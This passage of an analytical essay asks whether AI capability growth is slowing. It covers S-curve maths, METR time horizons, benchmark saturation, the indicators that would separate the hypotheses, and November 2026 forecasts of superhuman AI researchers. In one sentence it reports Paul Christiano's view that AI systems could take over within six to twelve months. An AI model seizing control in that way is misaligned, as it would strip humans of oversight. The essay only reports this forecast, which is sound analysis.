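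The panel's claim fits the industry's accounts better. The four largest buyers of AI hardware expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined run rate of about $130 billion. This comparison overstates the gap, because data centres last for years and serve many other customers, but OpenAI was also spending twice what it earned. The claim is less true of Anthropic, which had an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, after a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier, according to WGCU. The claim also covers returns at only one moment, so it can't show whether they are improving. Nor is it evidence that the models have stopped getting better, because neither economic output nor company profits measure what a model can do.

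## How would a plateau be recognised, and what do forecasters expect?

A plateau is a lasting slowdown in capability growth to well below its earlier rate. It would be hard to see at first, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Measurements of the best models are also too imprecise to show a small difference between the two.

### How late an S-curve shows its ceiling

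Suppose the time horizon follows a logistic curve with a ceiling K, and t is the time since it reached half of that ceiling. If T is the doubling time at the start, the curve is

x = K · u/(1 + u), where u = 2^(t/T)

Long before the midpoint, u is close to zero, so 1 + u is close to 1 and the curve is almost K · u, an ordinary exponential. Dividing the S-curve by this exponential gives 1/(1 + u), which equals 1 − x/K. The S-curve is therefore below this exponential by a fraction equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, and its growth rate has fallen by the same fraction.

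| Share of the ceiling reached (and shortfall) | Doubling times behind the exponential | Delay if T is four months | When this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.6 months | 13 months before the midpoint |
| 25% | 0.4 | 1.7 months | 6 months before |
| 50% | 1 | 4 months | at the midpoint |
| 75% | 2 | 8 months | 6 months after |
| 90% | 3.3 | 13 months | 13 months after |

At the midpoint of an S-curve, the percentage growth rate has halved, but the curve is only one doubling time behind the exponential trend. On a chart of AI models, this would look like a release that came four months late.

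*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that faster-than-exponential growth could also reach a limit. Such growth might last only a short time but still cover a very large range of capability.

The uncertainty in METR's latest horizons is far larger than these early shortfalls. METR estimates a horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the top is 3.4 times the estimate. If a later model's interval were equally wide relative to its estimate, the old trend would lie outside it only once the S-curve had reached 71% of its ceiling. With a four-month doubling time, that would be five months after the midpoint and about 18 months after growth had slowed by a tenth.

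More measurements would help. Four independent estimates of equal precision would rule out the trend at 46% of the ceiling. But METR gives every model the same few long tasks, so the errors in its estimates are partly shared.

Current data also can't show how high a ceiling might be. If 16 hours were a tenth of the ceiling, AI would level off at tasks of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and reach the midpoint in 13 months. If 16 hours were a hundredth of the ceiling, AI would level off at 1,600 hours and the midpoint would be more than two years away. The shortfall today would be 10% in the first case and 1% in the second, and METR can't detect either.

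Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* mocks people who answer every forecast with "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves). The slogan is true, but it is a poor objection to a forecast for 2027 or 2028 without some reason to think the ceiling is close. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), saw no sign of the trend levelling off and likewise considered it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

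### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The curve passed its midpoint on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. It fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340.

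That comparison favours the S-curve unfairly, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Their curve has an extra parameter, and they fitted it to minimise this same error, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors on the ordinary scale give early models almost no weight. A 20-minute error counts the same for GPT-5 as for GPT-4, even though it is about 9% of GPT-5's horizon and nearly six times GPT-4's.

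Later models exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve within months. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR's revised figures put o3's horizon at 2 hours in April 2025 and GPT-5's at 3.6 hours that August, so a midpoint in June implies a ceiling of roughly four to seven hours. Even the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview is above that range.

The paper's other model, which is harder to dismiss, treats the horizon as the product of the base model's ability and the boost from reasoning, and gives each its own S-curve. The base model's curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to pass its own in June 2026. This forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off.

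Multiplying several S-curves can produce near-exponential growth, because their growth rates add up. If two components each double the horizon every eight months, together they double it every four. When one levels off, the doubling time goes back to eight months, and growth stops only when both do. To keep up the old pace, developers must find a new component each time an old one levels off.

Ge and colleagues say that no one can tell from data alone whether another advance as large as reasoning will come. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought continued improvement was more likely than a plateau. Reasoning had improved models largely without bigger training runs, which suggested to them that more such techniques remained to be found. One success is limited evidence for the next, but the evidence from 2026 so far supports their view. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply that year,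 well after the date by which base models had supposedly passed their midpoint.

*Position*, a version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer title "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". The February paper was meant only to show that exponential forecasts were fragile. It does, but its own forecast was just as fragile.

### Levelling off in the test or in the models

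Test scores can level off even while models keep improving, because scores cannot exceed 100%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the best scores on MMLU, the exam-style test, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. At that pace they would have passed 100% during 2025, so the rise had to slow whether or not the models kept improving.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted growth curves to the record scores on several tests. The best fits for MMLU and GPQA Diamond were logistic curves that level off at 94% and 92%, respectively. The fitted ceiling for HumanEval, a programming test, was 104%, which is above the maximum possible score of 100%.

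The evidence for a bend was weak even on MMLU. The paper had only seven data points and compared the curves by AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). The logistic curve scored 25.9 and a straight line 27.0, and statisticians usually consider a gap of less than two too small to choose between models. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so a method that barely detects that ceiling is unlikely to detect one for AI as a whole.

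*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that a test's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of whether it would saturate, while question format had no strong effect.

A time horizon chart can flatten for a similar reason, because METR's older tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If three successive models had true horizons of 16, 32 and 64 hours and METR reported each as "at least 16 hours", the chart would show a flat line during two doublings. METR could check for this by giving all three models harder tasks. If the newest model did much better than the oldest, the limits of the older tasks would explain the flat line.

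Changing the test can also change the measured rate of progress. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models' time horizons on the old and new versions of METR's test. The gaps between models, measured in doublings, were about 1.2 times as large on the new version. A six-month doubling time would therefore become five months with no change in the models. Joining the two series without correcting for this would hide a real slowdown of 17% at the switch.

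The size of this effect is uncertain, since the interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39. METR (2026) reduced the problem by remeasuring 14 of its 33 earlier models, so people can compare those 14 on the same version.

### Testing for a change of slope

To test for a bend in the trend, Epoch AI fitted several curves to each measure, including a straight line and a hyperbola that bends upwards. It then checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting, because a more flexible curve nearly always gives a closer match to the data it was fitted to. The three measures that had accelerated by this test were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale and an index of mathematics tests.

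Analysts could test for a plateau in the same way, by comparing an unbroken line with one that becomes less steep at some point. Ideally, they should choose the date of the break before looking at the results, because someone who searches a noisy chart for a convincing bend will often find one even if the trend never changed.

The test needs time to detect a slowdown. If the ECI's growth dropped from 14 points a year to seven, a new model would be only 3.5 points below the old trend after six months, the same as if its developer had released it three months late. The gap would be seven points after a year and 14 after two.

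People were slow to notice the latest change in the trend, which was an acceleration. Epoch AI dates it to early 2024, as Todd points out, before the reports of a wall that November. For much of the following year, people argued publicly about whether the trend had stopped. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale as the ECI does, found that a forecast made in September 2024 would still have been slightly too low.

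The time horizon may also be a problematic measure for very long tasks. METR's Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that few projects are "intrinsically" a year long. A one-hour bug is hard to divide among several people, but a team can break a year's project into pieces that take a few weeks each. If AI agents could reliably finish 80-hour pieces and co-ordinate the rest, their time horizon, measured in hours of one person's work, might rise sharply without a similar rise in ability. She doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months. Still, a sudden upward bend in METR's chart would also need checking. One of her colleagues suggested measuring how long a large team would take instead.

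### What each hypothesis predicts

The table compares four possibilities for the next few years. The rates for steady growth are recent ones.

| Measure | Steady growth | Acceleration | Capability plateau | Revenue downturn without a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of new base models | Falls as their compute predicts | Falls faster than compute predicts | Stays flat although compute rises | Keeps falling until developers cut their orders for compute |
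| Time horizon | Doubles about every four months | Doubling time keeps getting shorter | Doubling time lengthens, even on harder tasks | Keeps doubling at first |
| ECI | Rises about 14 points a year | Rises faster over several releases | Rises much more slowly, even with new tests | Rises about 14 points a year at first |
| Success on real tasks | Rises steadily | Rises faster, especially on long tasks | Levels off on a fixed sample of tasks | Keeps rising |
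| Revenue | Grows | Grows, perhaps faster after a delay | May grow for years as use spreads | Falls, or misses companies' plans |
| Spending on chips and data centres | Grows with revenue | Grows, and chip rental prices rise | Continues at first because of existing orders | Falls at the next round of orders |

The strongest evidence for a plateau would be a slowdown on several capability measures that still had room for improvement, while training compute kept rising. If compute had slowed too, the cause could be a shortage or a deliberate pause. A revenue downturn would show up in sales and new orders before it affected capability measures, so for a year or two the order of events would help distinguish it from a plateau.

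One unusually good model isn't enough to show that progress is accelerating. Todd thought a very large training run was one of the likelier explanations for Mythos Preview's performance. Such a run would bring progress forward, but the developer couldn't sustain that pace.

Many events that make headlines, such as one disappointing model or a quarter of high spending, fit every column. Heavier use of AI is also ambiguous. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. The agents may have improved that month, or researchers may have found more uses for them. A flat loss isn't enough to establish a plateau either, as OpenAI's models showed before 2026.

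Chip rental prices are a less familiar indicator. Todd expects them to rise if AI starts doing much more valuable work, because companies would bid for the chips to run it. Prices had typically fallen about 30% a year, but in early 2026 they rose 30% in four months. He acknowledged that the rise might be a blip caused by demand for programming tools, in which case it would be weak evidence about future models.

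Agreement between measures is more convincing than any single measure, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues. But METR's time horizon and the ECI both rely on tasks that a computer can score, so they could be wrong in the same direction. Success on real assignments is a more independent check.

The results up to late November 2026 fit the plateau column badly. OpenAI's loss was falling, its agents' success rates on research tasks had at least doubled since March, and METR still found exponential gains in some abilities on its new, harder tasks. The results don't clearly favour acceleration over steady growth for the whole industry, because METR's estimate of the speed-up was 1.9 for Anthropic but only 1.4 for all developers. OpenAI's flat run rate may have been an early sign of a revenue downturn.

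### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, revised its forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 there will be "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

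They used several methods to date the SAR.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
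| A simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Most of the dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. They draw heavily on Anthropic's data, including its staff polls, and on METR's interpretation of that data.

The earliest date needs particular caution. Lifland and colleagues ran their model with many assumptions and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Even under the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by then. The February date therefore comes from rare runs of the model. The right response could be to trust those runs, change the model, or doubt the 1.7 figure. The group looked for a mistake in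 the model but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were reacting to them too strongly. He argues that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. In his view, getting from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to an AI that matches top experts in nearly every field (TED-AI) might take much longer, for example because developers would need data from other fields. Anyone who already expected that delay would have no reason to change their mind because of METR's report.

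He also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, because METR didn't rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would alone have made progress about 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

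His most original argument uses a survey from OpenAI. To attribute most of the acceleration to AI's help, he had earlier assumed that it made researchers seven times as fast. By his calculation, a company in that position should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. But when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. From such answers, Tadepalli estimates a 1.3-fold gain for researchers and only about a 1.1-fold speed-up in overall progress.

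This is a useful check on the polls, because people have to think about what they would give up. But Tadepalli acknowledges that the researchers were comparing frontier AI with the older GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. They also worked at OpenAI, where AI may have helped less than at Anthropic. He expects the true speed-up to be somewhat higher than 1.1.

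Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He gives a little under a 50% chance of a SAR in 2027, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicts very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

None of these forecasts has a plateau as its main scenario. The International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio's team and backed by 30 countries, covers a wider range of scenarios, from a plateau to rapid acceleration.

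### Why definitions move the dates

Forecasters who seem to disagree may be predicting different events.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 2025 | AI completes month-long tasks with 80% reliability | About four years away |
| Amodei | February 2026 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields | 50/50 within one to three years, 90% within ten |
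| Cotra | Early 2026 | AI does all AI research, with no people needed | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | A little under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The definition of a SAR is less demanding than its name suggests. A company has one when it would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. People might still add something useful to the AI's work at that point, whereas Cotra's event requires that they are no longer needed. The AI Futures Project also forecasts an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which it defined in its August update as AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

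Forecasters who expect the same progress can also give different dates because they require different success rates. Greenblatt's forecast, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), assumes that the horizon doubles every 170 days. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost 11 times its 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. At Greenblatt's pace, a model with the same ratio would reach month-long tasks at a 50% success rate about 19 months before it reached them at 80%.

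Forecasters can also summarise the same distribution by its most likely year or by its median, and the two can differ. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and smaller chances to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. This caused confusion about AI 2027 from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and Kokotajlo later said that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario.

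Lifland's forecasts for 2027 also assume that developers don't deliberately slow down much. If developers followed Amodei's call to pace the frontier and no SAR appeared that year, its absence would not count against the forecast.

### How well have forecasters done?

Some forecasts made at the start of 2026 soon looked too low. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, assuming that the pace of 2019–2025 would continue or speed up slightly. She gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months takes about three doublings, or one every 3.3 months. Nobody can score either forecast well, because horizons that long are beyond what METR could reliably measure.

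Greenblatt's slower pace is also hard to rule out. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025, a doubling every 170 days would give about 10 or 11 hours by the spring of 2026, while a doubling every four months would give about 14 to 17. Both results fall inside METR's interval for Mythos Preview, although over a full year the slower pace multiplies the horizon by 4.4 and the faster one by eight.

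AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures in its first year or so. Its forecasters found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure that depended largely on benchmark scores and data centre construction. According to a discussion on Second Thoughts, they put AI's speed-up of research at 17% of what they had predicted. Revenue was at 80% of the predicted level and later exceeded it.

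In the AXRP podcast episode *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland agreed that people should judge the scenario mainly on the general shape and speed of events, since many of its details were bound to be wrong. This is reasonable for a story, but it makes the scenario harder to refute, so the numbers for research speed-up and revenue are a better test.

The group has moved its own forecasts both later and earlier. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, an update at the end of December 2025 put superintelligence in 2034, and Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. By August 2026, he gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. In November, the group calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

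METR's estimates put the start of Anthropic's acceleration at about October 2025. The pace had therefore been rising for about two months when the AI Futures Project pushed its dates back, because the public evidence available then still suggested slower progress. The change from 17% of the predicted speed-up to five months ahead of schedule is so large that differences in estimation method probably account for part of it.

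The claims for 2027 will be easier to check. Naam notes that influential forecasts imply that by then AI will be able to complete tasks that would take a person years. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still often needed help with tasks of a few hours.
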